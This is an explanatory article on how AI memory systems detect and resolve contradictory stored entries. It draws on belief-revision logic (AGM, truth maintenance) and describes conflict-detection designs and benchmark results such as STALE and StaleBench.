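# How AI memory systems handle contradictions when they write and consolidate memories

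## Memory stores and how contradictions get into them

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they don't change while people use it. Its only other source of information is its context window, which holds the instructions, messages and documents that the surrounding software supplies for a given reply. A new session starts with an empty window. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the memory software of that name, gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian in one session and gets chicken as a dinner suggestion in another. Longer context windows only delay the problem. Months of conversation outgrow any window, and long before that, the one line about diet becomes hard to find among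 hours of talk about programming.

Developers work around this with a memory store, which is text or records kept outside the model's weights that the software can retrieve in later sessions. Each stored item is called an entry, whether it is a fact, a note, a line in a file or a summary. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, need a store as much as chat assistants do. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that has no store and on Monday retries the same fix that crashed the build on Friday.

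People move house, change their minds and misspeak, so a new entry eventually conflicts with an old one. Some systems then delete the old entry, some keep it but flag it, and many simply keep both.

### What a store looks like

The most common form is a pile of short text records, such as "prefers window seats", with a search function on top. The search works by embedding. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. To compare a query q with an entry m, the software usually computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings e(q) and e(m):

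sim(q, m) = e(q) · e(m) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(m)‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. Top-k retrieval ranks the entries by this score and puts the k highest into the context window. For instance, *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) used a small embedding model that produces 384 numbers per text and retrieved up to six entries, leaving out any that scored below 0.3.

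That score doesn't account for an entry's age or whether it is true. "Lives in Tokyo" and "moved to Osaka" both match "where does the user live?" reasonably well, and an entry that stopped being true in May scores the same in June as it did in January.

A second form always keeps memories in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. Letta, a company whose design developed from a research system called MemGPT, offers this as memory blocks, which are pieces of text that the agent can rewrite. Each block has a label, a description and a character limit. Letta's *Context Hierarchy* recommends fewer than 20 blocks per agent, each under 50,000 characters, and reserves them for information the agent always needs, such as the user's name. Less important memories go into a searchable archive with no limit on the number of entries.

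A third option is to store memories in files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude creates, reads, edits and deletes files in a directory that persists between sessions. At the start of each session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads instruction files that people write and notes that Claude has written.

Finally, some stores are graphs, in which nodes stand for people, places or things and edges stand for the relations between them. For example, Chhikara and colleagues connect a node for Alice to a node for San Francisco with an edge labelled "lives in". A graph makes it easy to find what else the store holds about Alice, unlike a collection of text records. Production systems often combine several of these forms.

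### Writing, consolidation and reading

New information enters the store at write time. Typically a model reads the latest messages, picks out what seems worth keeping and writes it as an entry. This often happens in the middle of a conversation, so it has to be quick. Consolidation is a later pass that merges, rewrites or removes some of the stored entries. It can run overnight or once a week, so it doesn't have to be quick. Reading returns entries to the context window, either through a search or because the software loads them every time.

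Du puts the cycle into two equations. The agent's action at step t is

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

where π is the model's way of choosing an action, x_t the new input, M_t the store, R the reading operation and g_t the current goals. The store then becomes

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

where o_t is feedback from the environment and r_t any reward signal. Writing and consolidation both belong to U. Du is firm that U should not simply append, meaning add the new entry and leave every older one as it was; a well-designed U also removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. The equations also explain why mistakes last. The store shapes the action and the action shapes the next store, so one bad write can do damage for many steps.

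### A small store with three conflicts

The following example is invented, but the bicycle and the broken leg come from *STALE*, a benchmark of outdated memories (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

| When | Label | Entry or statement |
|---|---|---|
| January | m1 | lives in Tokyo |
| January | m2 | cycles to work every day |
| January | m3 | allergic to penicillin |
| March | s1 | a Tokyo cycling commuter (a summary the system wrote itself) |
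| May and June | n1 | moved to Osaka |
| May and June | n2 | broke a leg yesterday |
| May and June | n3 | the allergy is my brother's, I misspoke |

The move to Osaka is a change, because m1 was true when the system wrote it and became false later. The message about the allergy is a correction, because m3 was already false when it was written. Logicians who study belief change distinguish these two cases. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do too in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, and they warn against settling every conflict in favor of the newest entry. They also point out that some entries that appear to contradict each other are compatible. For example, a user may want short answers at work and long ones at home.

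The broken leg is harder to classify. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, in which a later statement invalidates an earlier entry without explicitly contradicting it. More specifically, it is a propagated conflict, because news about the user's health affects an entry about their commute, which says that they cycle to work.

By the end of June, a well-kept store should hold this:

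- The user lives in Osaka and used to live in Tokyo. The old address is still true as history, and somebody may ask about it.
- The user is not cycling to work at present. Daily cycling was true earlier in the year and may be true again once the leg heals, so m2 needs suspending more than deleting. The move muddies it further, since nobody has mentioned how the user gets to work in Osaka.
- The user is not allergic to penicillin, and the brother is. Here there is no history to preserve beyond the fact that the user made the claim and took it back. A record reading "allergic from January to June" would be false.
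- The summary s1 no longer describes the user's present life. Both halves of it have failed, even though no message ever referred to it.

The last item is easy to forget. A derived entry, like s1, is one the system built from other entries. s1 can be corrected only if something links it to m1 and m2. That link is its provenance, the record of which messages or entries it came from.

### Why the old entries survive

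None of this looks difficult in a store this small, because a model could reread all seven lines at every write. Real stores are bigger. When Behnam and Wang replayed benchmark chat histories through version 2.0.18 of Mem0, the resulting stores averaged 291 entries. Rereading them all to record that a user has moved would keep the user waiting.

So the software considers only part of the store. The company behind Mem0 says in its announcement of Mem0's *Dream*, a feature that cleans up stores, that each write decision uses only the current conversation and a small set of similar memories. In the 2025 design that Chhikara and colleagues tested, that set was the ten most similar entries, or about one in thirty for a store of 291.

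The announcement uses the same two cities as the example above. If the system does not retrieve "lives in Tokyo" as a similar memory when it writes "moved to Osaka", it does not connect the two and keeps both. The search will often find m1, since both sentences concern where somebody lives. But a user who is about to move has probably spent weeks asking about flats, schools and removal firms in Osaka, and entries about those could easily fill all ten places in the search results.

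The contradiction with the broken leg is harder to detect. "Broke a leg yesterday" and "cycles to work every day" (m2) have little in common beyond mentioning a day, so a similarity search is unlikely to retrieve m2. Even if it does, the model still has to infer that people with broken legs do not cycle.

In the allergy example, the search is easy because both texts are about an allergy. The risk is in how the system phrases the new entry. If it shortens n3 to "the user's brother is allergic to penicillin", the new entry is compatible with m3, since two siblings can both be allergic. The entry leaves out "I misspoke", which marked n3 as a correction, so a later consolidation pass that looks only at the entries will find no contradiction to repair.

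Some contradictions arise because the system wrote an unconfirmed suggestion to memory as a fact. For example, an assistant suggests a Friday deadline, the user changes the subject, and the system stores "the deadline is Friday". When the user later gives the real deadline, it can conflict with that entry. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of the long-term stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, between 86% and 100% appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

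Contradictions can also enter a store when several agents write to it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service that lets many agents work on one store at the same time without overwriting each other's files. Two agents can still record contradictory information in different files. The service logs which agent and session each memory came from, so a later reader can start by checking the sources of the conflicting memories.

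### How common the problem is

Mem0, one of the few companies to have published a number from real use, said in its announcement that the median active project has "a few hundred" memories that duplicate or contradict others in the same project.

This is a vendor's own figure, from a post that promotes the remedy, and it does not separate duplicates from contradictions. The documentation for Mem0's *Dream* treats "User has a dog named Rex" and a fuller sentence about Rex the golden retriever as duplicates to merge, but a Subaru that the user has since sold as an outdated fact to mark as replaced. If nearly all of the few hundred entries are duplicates, the stores are untidy but mostly right, whereas they are in poor shape if half are outdated facts. The post also doesn't give the total number of entries, and a project can serve many users, so a few hundred might be most of a store or a small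 fraction of it.

Duplicates can still cause contradictions. If the system has recorded the penicillin allergy three times in different words, a correction has to retire all three copies. If it retires only one, the other two contradict the corrected memory.

The replay by Behnam and Wang offers some outside evidence. It added 11,651 memories and never updated or deleted any. They did not count how many of those memories conflict, but any conflict that enters a store will stay there if nothing is updated or deleted.

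### What a leftover contradiction does at reading

Old entries in a store matter because retrieval doesn't reliably skip them. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) took facts that had changed over the years, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for, fed every version into a store in date order, and asked for the current one. Plain embedding search put an outdated version first on 53% of the 468 test questions. This is close to a coin flip because the old and new versions both name Sagan, as does the question, and nothing else in the score favours the newer one.

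Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, examined the text that reaches the model before it answers. In a store with no mechanism for resolving updates, 70.3% of 1,200 prompts contained a superseded value, usually beside the current one. Their test revises four facts out of five, a much larger share than changes in most people's lives. They therefore reweighted the results to represent a store in which 70% of facts never change. With no mechanism for resolving updates, about 60% of prompts then had the current value with no outdated value or mix-up between people of the same name, compared with 88% for a store that retired old values.

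Small models don't always choose the newer of two contradictory statements, even when told which is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Replacing an irrelevant statement with an outdated version of the answer reduced accuracy on 74 questions from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The larger model did much better, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better still. The test's "updates" were also often false in the real world (in one, Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models' training favored the outdated answer. Training wouldn't favor a user's old address over a new one in this way.

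File-based stores have the same weakness even without search, because contradictory lines can load together. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", and advises them to periodically review their files and remove anything outdated or conflicting.

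## What it takes to reconcile two stored beliefs

Logicians and computer scientists studied contradictory beliefs long before chatbots had memories. Programmers needed ways to update databases, and philosophers wanted to know which beliefs a rational person should give up when new information contradicts them. The dominant theory is still AGM, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It names the operations that memory software performs and sets conditions that a good result has to meet.

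### Expansion, contraction and revision

In AGM, a set of sentences K represents everything somebody believes. The set is closed under logical consequence, meaning any sentence that follows from K is already in K. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all consequences of K. No real person has worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls closure an unrealistic but useful idealization. It also says that the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what a person is committed to believing.

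K can change in three ways:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p, together with enough other sentences that the remaining ones no longer imply p.
- Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Revision can be built from the other two operations, using a formula called the Levi identity:

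K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". The formula says to remove the denial of p first, then add p.

We ignore closure for now and start with a store of three sentences. Sentence t is "the user lives in Tokyo", a is "the user is allergic to penicillin", and r is the rule "nobody who lives in Tokyo also lives in Osaka". Then the user reports living in Osaka (o). No stored sentence contradicts o by itself, but t and r together imply ¬o, so adding o consistently requires removing at least one of them.

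The largest subsets of the store that don't imply ¬o are {t, a} and {r, a}. Partial meet contraction, the method Alchourrón and colleagues studied, selects the best of these subsets and keeps whatever the selected ones have in common. If it selects {r, a}, it removes the Tokyo address. If it selects {t, a}, it removes the rule, and the user has two recorded homes. If it treats the two subsets as equally good, it removes both the old address and the rule, leaving only the allergy. Logic permits all three outcomes, so choosing the best one requires some other criterion.

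AGM does restrict the result, through six basic postulates for revision.

| Postulate | Condition | In a memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Success | K * p contains p | After the move, the store contains the Osaka address |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent, unless p contradicts itself | Tokyo and Osaka aren't both the user's only home |
| Inclusion | K * p contains nothing that isn't in K + p | The move doesn't add a guess about a new job |
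| Vacuity | If K doesn't contain ¬p, then K * p = K + p | News of a pet cat removes nothing |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs give the same result | Two ways of wording the same move have the same effect |
| Closure | K * p contains all of its own consequences | No text store does this |

*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) describes extensionality as the irrelevance of syntax to revision. This is hard to achieve in memory software because the wording of an entry affects which older entries a search retrieves and whether a model notices a conflict.

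The postulates also allow a system to discard more than it needs to. The encyclopedia describes an operation that satisfies them even though, whenever p contradicts K, it discards all of K and keeps only p and its consequences. A memory system could therefore satisfy the postulates while deleting everything else it had stored about a user whenever the user reported a new address. A usable standard also has to protect unrelated entries.

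### Why a text store survives a contradiction

A system that adds "lives in Osaka" without removing "lives in Tokyo" has performed an expansion without the contraction that should come first. In a closed set, this would add every sentence in the language, because a contradiction implies every sentence. Suppose K contains both "the user lives in Tokyo" and "the user does not live in Tokyo". The first sentence implies that the user lives in Tokyo or owns a boat. Combined with the second, this implies that the user owns a boat. The same argument works for any other sentence. Every inconsistent closed set is therefore the whole language, and no later repair can recover what K used to contain.

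A text store can contain a contradiction and remain usable because nothing derives every logical consequence of its contents. The software keeps the lines that somebody wrote, and the model that reads them draws only a few conclusions. If the store lists two addresses for the same person, the model may suggest a restaurant in the wrong city, but it won't infer unrelated claims from the contradiction.

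Logicians call a set of sentences like this a belief base. It isn't closed under consequence, and it contains only beliefs that somebody holds in their own right. Other beliefs follow from these but have no independent standing, so they disappear when their support does. Since two belief bases can contain different contradictions, repair is possible. The encyclopedia's name for the repair is consolidation, which in logic means removing the more dispensable sentences until the rest are consistent. (In memory software, the word has a broader meaning.)

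Belief bases also allow the two steps of revision to happen in either order. Internal revision removes ¬p before adding p, as in the Levi identity. External revision adds p first and then removes ¬p, so the base temporarily contains both. A memory system that settles conflicts at write time performs internal revision. One that appends all day and cleans up at night performs external revision if the cleanup finds the conflict, and until then the assistant answers from a contradictory store.

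### Corrections and changes

AGM is better suited to correcting a knowledge base than to recording changes in the world. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguish "revision", which incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same, from "update", which brings a knowledge base up to date after the world has changed. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe an update.

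The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book on the table, you should conclude that there is no magazine. If they tell you that someone has since put a book on the table, you shouldn't conclude that, because the magazine may already have been there. So what you can conclude from learning that there is a book on the table depends on whether the table has changed.

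One solution, which Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed, is to attach a time to each sentence. The user's message about the penicillin allergy (n3: "the allergy is my brother's, I misspoke") is then a revision. It applies to January as well as June, so the system must remove "allergic, January". The move to Osaka (n1) is an update, which adds "lives in Osaka, May" and keeps "lives in Tokyo, January", because both can be true. The system must only stop treating the January address as current, which some memory systems do with validity dates.

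The distinction also matters for anything the system wrote in between. Suppose it made a note in February to remind the user's dentist about penicillin. That note was a mistake from the start, but a February summary that described the user as a Tokyo resident was correct and only needs a date.

Updates can also depend on the old value. One of Katsuno and Mendelzon's examples is the instruction to increase Joe's salary by 5%. If a system appends "Joe got a 5% raise", it hasn't recorded his current salary, and if it overwrites the old figure with that sentence, it can no longer calculate the current one. The system has to read the old figure, calculate the new one and store that.

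### Withdrawing what rested on a belief

Two people can believe the same things and still respond differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, but Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favor, while Bob now expects her not to.

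Memory stores tend to resemble Abe. The summary s1, "a Tokyo cycling commuter", follows from m1 ("lives in Tokyo") and m2 ("cycles to work every day"). Because the system stored s1 as a separate entry, deleting m1 leaves s1 in place. If s1 were only a consequence of a belief base, it would disappear with m1. Nguyen and colleagues warn that in graph memories, a claim in a user's profile can likewise remain active after the interaction that supported it is gone.

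In 1979, Jon Doyle built a program to deal with this problem, which he called a truth maintenance system and later preferred to call "reason maintenance". As Doyle explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), the program stores nodes, which can stand for beliefs, and reasons, which record how one belief depends on others. A reason (I, O, c) supports the conclusion c as long as the program accepts every node in the list I and none in the list O.

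The reason for the summary would be ({m1, m2}, {}, s1). When the program stops accepting m1, this reason fails. If s1 has no other reason, the program stops accepting s1 too.

A belief stays in the store if it has an independent justification. Suppose a hospital letter also listed the penicillin allergy. If the user takes back the original statement, the letter still supports the allergy entry, and an assistant should probably keep the warning until somebody explains why the letter lists the allergy. The support can't be circular, so the system can't keep two summaries just because it derived each from the other.

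The list O can handle the broken leg if the reason is ({m2}, {"the user has a broken leg"}, "the user is cycling to work at present"). When the user reports the injury, the system suspends the conclusion but keeps m2 as a record of the habit. When the leg heals, the conclusion returns without anyone mentioning the commute again. However, somebody has to write "broken leg" into the reason, and a person who hears about a bicycle commute in January is unlikely to think of it.

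Doyle's program couldn't help with that, because it had no access to what its nodes meant. The rest of the software had to mark which nodes represented contradictions. The program then traced each contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and retracted one of them. If no assumptions were involved, it left the contradiction in place. A language model can supply some of the missing judgment, since it can infer that someone with a broken leg isn't cycling. Benchmarks are needed to measure how often it makes such inferences about stored entries.

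Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes a lot of work and is rarely useful, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. The philosopher Gilbert Harman added that people don't remember their reasons. Doyle replied that a program doesn't need to imitate human memory, and that Gärdenfors had never compared how much work the two approaches take. If reasons contain no O lists (lists of beliefs that must be absent for a reason to apply), updating the beliefs takes time at worst cubic in the number of beliefs that the reasons mention, and usually much less. A program can also record reasons and consult them only when convenient.

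Doyle's position is the stronger one for memory software, because storing the identifiers of a few messages beside a summary takes almost no space and users correct their assistants fairly often. The hard part is recording the right identifiers. If the system links a summary of 50 messages to all of them, a trivial edit to any one will flag the summary for review, but if it links the summary to none, even an important correction won't flag it.

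### Which entry should stand

AGM chooses between t and r by entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation. It removes the least entrenched beliefs first. Laws of nature usually rank above single facts because they explain a great deal. The rule that people live in one city at a time likewise outranks any particular address, so AGM removes the Tokyo address.

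The theory doesn't specify where the ranking comes from. Doyle lists some of the grounds people use: a belief may be more entrenched because it is more specific, more recent, of longer standing, more probable or from a source with higher authority. Recency and long standing give opposite rankings. Most of the grounds also rank only some pairs of beliefs. For example, a source's authority on drug allergies doesn't help rank beliefs about where the user lives.

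Many memory systems avoid this by letting the newest entry win. That amounts to applying the Success postulate to everything that arrives, and the encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the six. Newest-wins is reasonable when a user says they have moved. But suppose that the user has moved to Osaka and one of the following happens in July:

- After a long week, the user jokes, "I live at the office now."
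- The user pastes in a friend's email that says "we've finally moved to Sapporo" and asks for a translation.
- The user asks about schools in Nagoya on behalf of a sister, and the system infers a move to Nagoya.
- The user uploads an old CV with an address in Kyoto.

Each of these could produce an entry newer than "moved to Osaka", and a newest-wins rule would replace a true address with a false one every time. With the CV, the system treats the date it wrote the entry as the date the information applies to.

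Logicians have developed several kinds of revision that can reject new information. In semi-revision, a new sentence that contradicts old ones is accepted only if it has more epistemic value than they do. Credibility-limited revision accepts only inputs from a defined credible set, so it would keep out the friend's email if that set excluded pasted text. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with them. If that core included the user's allergies, it would reject even the user's genuine correction about penicillin.

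Ranking the sources helps with some of these cases. A direct statement from the user should normally outrank an inference by the system, however recent. But the user was also the source of the false allergy entry, so ranking sources doesn't resolve the conflict between m3 and n3. The system can resolve it if it has kept the user's words "I misspoke".

Asking the user is often the best way to resolve a conflict that matters, though it takes some of their attention. An overnight pass runs while the user is away, so it has to save the question for the next session. In the meantime the system needs a default, which should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong guess about a favorite restaurant hardly matters, but a wrong guess about a penicillin allergy could hurt someone, so the allergy warning should stay, marked as disputed.

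Sometimes the system should keep both entries, as with the user who wants short answers at work and long ones at home. A user with a flat in each city would be another case, and there the system should give up the rule r. But keeping both entries reconciles them only if the system writes the context into each one, since otherwise it has just added the new entry alongside the old one.

Any system will sometimes choose wrongly, whatever rule it uses, and restoring the old entry may not repair the damage. Under AGM's Recovery postulate for contraction, removing a belief and then adding it again restores everything that was lost with it. The encyclopedia calls this the most debated postulate in the field and gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. Later, they learn from a reliable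 source that she had a child. Recovery would bring back the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, even though the only source for them was the novel.

Recovery doesn't hold in general for belief bases. If a system deletes m1 and s1 and then finds that the user never left Tokyo, re-adding m1 won't bring back s1. Doyle's program could restore s1 because it would still have the reason that linked them. Other systems need a saved copy of the store or a log of changes. AGM has no such log. Camargo notes that the revised beliefs include the new information but not the fact that somebody supplied it.

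### Settling only part of a store

A system could check its whole store for contradictions after every write. For sentences in propositional logic, this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe AGM revision as co-NP-complete in the worst case and consider exact revision infeasible in large applications.

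Memory stores contain ordinary text, so a language model has to read the entries to judge whether they contradict each other. The number of comparisons becomes the obstacle. A store of 291 entries, the average in Behnam and Wang's replay, contains 42,195 pairs, and checking all of them would still miss some contradictions.

Three beliefs can be contradictory together even when any two of them are compatible. In his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Checking every set of three entries for such a contradiction would take about four million checks in a store of 291 entries.

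Lewis didn't go on to believe everything that follows from a contradiction. His explanation was that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which came into play in different situations and never all at once. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast to southwest. He had replaced both of his original directions, which a system can't do if it only chooses between an old entry and a new one.

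*Local Change* (Wassermann and Hansson, 1999) defines operations that change only the relevant part of a belief base, since an agent may have a very large number of beliefs but uses only a few at a time. *Local Diagnosis* (Wassermann, 2000) applies the same strategy to finding faults in a system. It isolates the part of the system's description that is relevant to an observation, then solves the problem within that part.

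The result then depends on which beliefs count as relevant. Many logicians have followed Nuel Belnap's suggestion that two propositions are relevant to each other if expressing them requires some of the same basic vocabulary. With this test, a system can update a user's address without reconsidering their allergies. But the test misses the connection between "broke a leg" and "cycles to work" unless the store also contains a rule about injuries and bicycles. That rule is usually in the model's weights, not the store, so shared vocabulary is as poor a guide here as similarity search.

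A memory system can reasonably leave a contradiction alone if nothing uses both entries at once. For example, an agent with separate folders for two clients can keep a different definition of "active customer" in each. The difference becomes a problem when the agent reads both folders to write one report. The system therefore only needs to resolve contradictions between entries that the model will read together, but it also needs a way to do this when it combines entries that the model used to read separately.

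### Five questions for a memory system

The same five questions apply to any mechanism for handling contradictions, whether it works at write time, overnight or when the model reads the store.

1. **Does it find the old entry?** This includes entries that the new one contradicts only by implication, such as the cycling commute after the broken leg.
2. **Does it judge the kind of conflict?** A change should leave the old value as history, a correction should not, and a joke should alter nothing.
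3. **Does it produce one current value?** If two values hold in different contexts, the entries have to state those contexts.
4. **Does it revise derived entries?** Once the user has moved, "a Tokyo cycling commuter" can't remain as a description of the present.
5. **Can someone undo the change?** That requires the old text, the reason for replacing it, and a record of whatever else changed at the same time.

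## Finding the older entries that a new fact contradicts

When a user says they have moved to Osaka, memory software has to find the stored entries that the move might contradict, such as an old Tokyo address. A search returns a few candidates, and then a rule or a language model checks whether any of them conflicts with the new fact. The Tokyo address can survive because the search didn't return it or because the check missed the conflict. The store looks the same in both cases, but a better search can fix only the first.

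### Searching by similarity, entity or key

Most systems search for older entries by embedding similarity. Graph stores can also search by entity, which returns every entry connected to the same person, place or thing. A key lookup is more specific because a key combines a subject with an attribute, such as (user, home city). It returns whatever the store already holds under that key.

In the small store with the Tokyo address, these searches miss different things:

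| New message | Old entry to find | Similarity | Entity | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moved to Osaka | m1: lives in Tokyo | Likely, unless entries about Osaka flats crowd it out | Yes | Yes, if both entries name the attribute the same way |
| moved to Osaka | s1: a Tokyo cycling commuter | Possible | Yes | No, the summary covers several attributes |
| broke a leg yesterday | m2: cycles to work every day | Unlikely | Yes | No, injury and commute are different attributes |
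| the allergy is my brother's | m3: allergic to penicillin | Likely | Not if the system files the message under the brother | Not if the system files the message under the brother |

Entity search does well here only because it returns everything about the user. In a personal assistant's store, nearly every entry is about the user, so the search hardly narrows anything down. It would be much more useful to a sales team with notes on hundreds of clients.

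A key lookup returns only the entries stored under a given attribute name, so the Tokyo address will still be found however many entries there are about Osaka flats. But it relies on the model naming attributes consistently when it writes entries. If the model wrote "home city" in January and "current residence" in May, the lookup finds nothing and the memory store keeps both addresses for the user.

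Names cause similar trouble, because people introduce someone by their full name and then shorten it. Murshed measured this effect using StaleBench's 468 changing facts. Each method had to group the statements about the same fact, and it missed a conflict whenever it put versions of one fact in separate groups. The table shows how often this happened when every statement used the full name, and when later statements used a short form ("Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard").

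| Method | Facts split, full names | Facts split, short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above a threshold | 22.6% | 55.3% |
| Exact name match | 0.4% | 89.3% |
| Approximate name match | 0.4% | 13.2% |
| Name match with a list of aliases | 0.4% | 6.6% |

Exact matching is almost perfect when names are written in full, but it makes errors when they are shortened. A list of aliases fixes most of these errors but adds some false matches: the number of groups that mixed different facts rose from 2 with full names to 25 with short names.

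These results overstate how well name matching would work for personal memory. The test had only one fact about nearly every person or organization, so finding the name also found the fact. A user's memory store has one main subject and hundreds of facts.

A missed entry also limits whatever comes after the search. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, which retrieves the five stored facts nearest to a new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With the model GLM-4.6 making those decisions, a later search put the current value first for 95.3% of 150 facts when statements used full names, but only 71.3% when they used short forms. A shortened statement often failed to bring up the older, full-name version, so the model had no chance to edit it. (Part of the drop has another cause. Short forms also made the final search harder, and even a system with perfect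 matching fell from 98.7% to 88.7%.)

### Engram's detection ladder

A system can combine these searches and save the expensive ones for difficult cases. Wang (2026), in *Less Context, More Accuracy*, describes an open-source memory engine called Engram that works this way. It saves messages as they arrive without calling a language model. A background process later turns them into facts with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (user, lives in, Tokyo), and compares new facts with old ones through a series of checks:

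1. Exact slot match. A slot is a subject plus a predicate. (user, lives in, Osaka) has the same slot as the Tokyo fact and a different object, which suggests an update.
2. Embedding similarity. This catches the same attribute under another predicate, such as "is based in".
3. Content subsumption, which means checking whether one claim contains the other. "Lives in Osaka, near the castle" contains "lives in Osaka", so it adds detail and contradicts nothing.
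4. A language model, but only for cases that are still ambiguous. If two claims clearly contradict each other and their dates put them in order, Engram marks the older one as no longer valid without asking a model.

Comparing entries by slot takes little compute if most conflicts are as plain as a change of address. However, it can flag entries that don't conflict. For example, (user, allergic to, penicillin) and (user, allergic to, peanuts) share a slot and have different objects, but both can be true.

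A more serious problem is that the language model receives only the pairs that the earlier checks flag. Those checks start when a new fact arrives for a slot that already holds something. The fact (user, broke, leg) doesn't share a slot with (user, cycles to, work), and the wording isn't similar either. The pair is therefore never flagged as ambiguous or passed to the language model, which is the only component that could connect a broken leg with cycling.

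Wang tested Engram on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. Engram answered 83.6% correctly from about 9,600 tokens of retrieved text (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 73.2% for the same model reading the full history of about 79,000 tokens. On questions about information the user had updated, Engram scored 87.5%. These scores measure the engine as a whole, so they don't show how many conflicts the ladder caught. The retrieved text also included raw conversation and session summaries, which could have supplied the new value even if the ladder had missed the conflict. Wang hasn't yet tested the engine with one component removed at a time.

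### STALE: conflicts that nobody states outright

Chao and colleagues built STALE (May 2026) to measure the conflicts that a ladder like this would miss. Each of its 400 scenarios pairs a user's old statement with a later one that implicitly conflicts with it. Language models wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed them. The two statements appear in a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens long. Chao and colleagues filtered the other sessions to remove anything else relevant to the conflict.

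In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user based in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities at a new place in Austin. The other half are propagated conflicts, where the statements concern different attributes. In one, a user who loves cycling ten miles to work later complains about six more weeks in a leg cast.

Each scenario comes with three questions, or 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, they are:

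- **Recognition:** does the user still commute by bike?
- **Premise resistance:** since the user enjoys the ride, which scenic route could they take tomorrow? A good answer challenges the premise.
- **Unprompted use:** the user has to be in the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there, without mentioning bicycles or legs.

Unprompted use is closest to what people want from an assistant, since few users will ask whether an old entry still holds. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240. In most of its mistakes, it graded too strictly.

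The project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, lists the scores below and includes Claude Opus 4.6, which isn't in the original paper. All figures are percentages, and each pair lists same-attribute conflicts first and propagated conflicts second.

| System | Overall | Recognition | Premise resistance | Unprompted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 |
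| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 / 21.0 | 10.0 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 |
| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 |
| A-MEM | 5.1 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 |
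| CUPMEM | 68.0 | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 |

The first four rows list plain models that read the history directly. LightMem, Mem0, Zep and A-MEM are memory frameworks, and CUPMEM is Chao and colleagues' own prototype.

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of same-attribute conflicts when asked about them directly, but it challenged only 30% of questions that assumed the old state still held. It did worse on propagated conflicts for every type of question.

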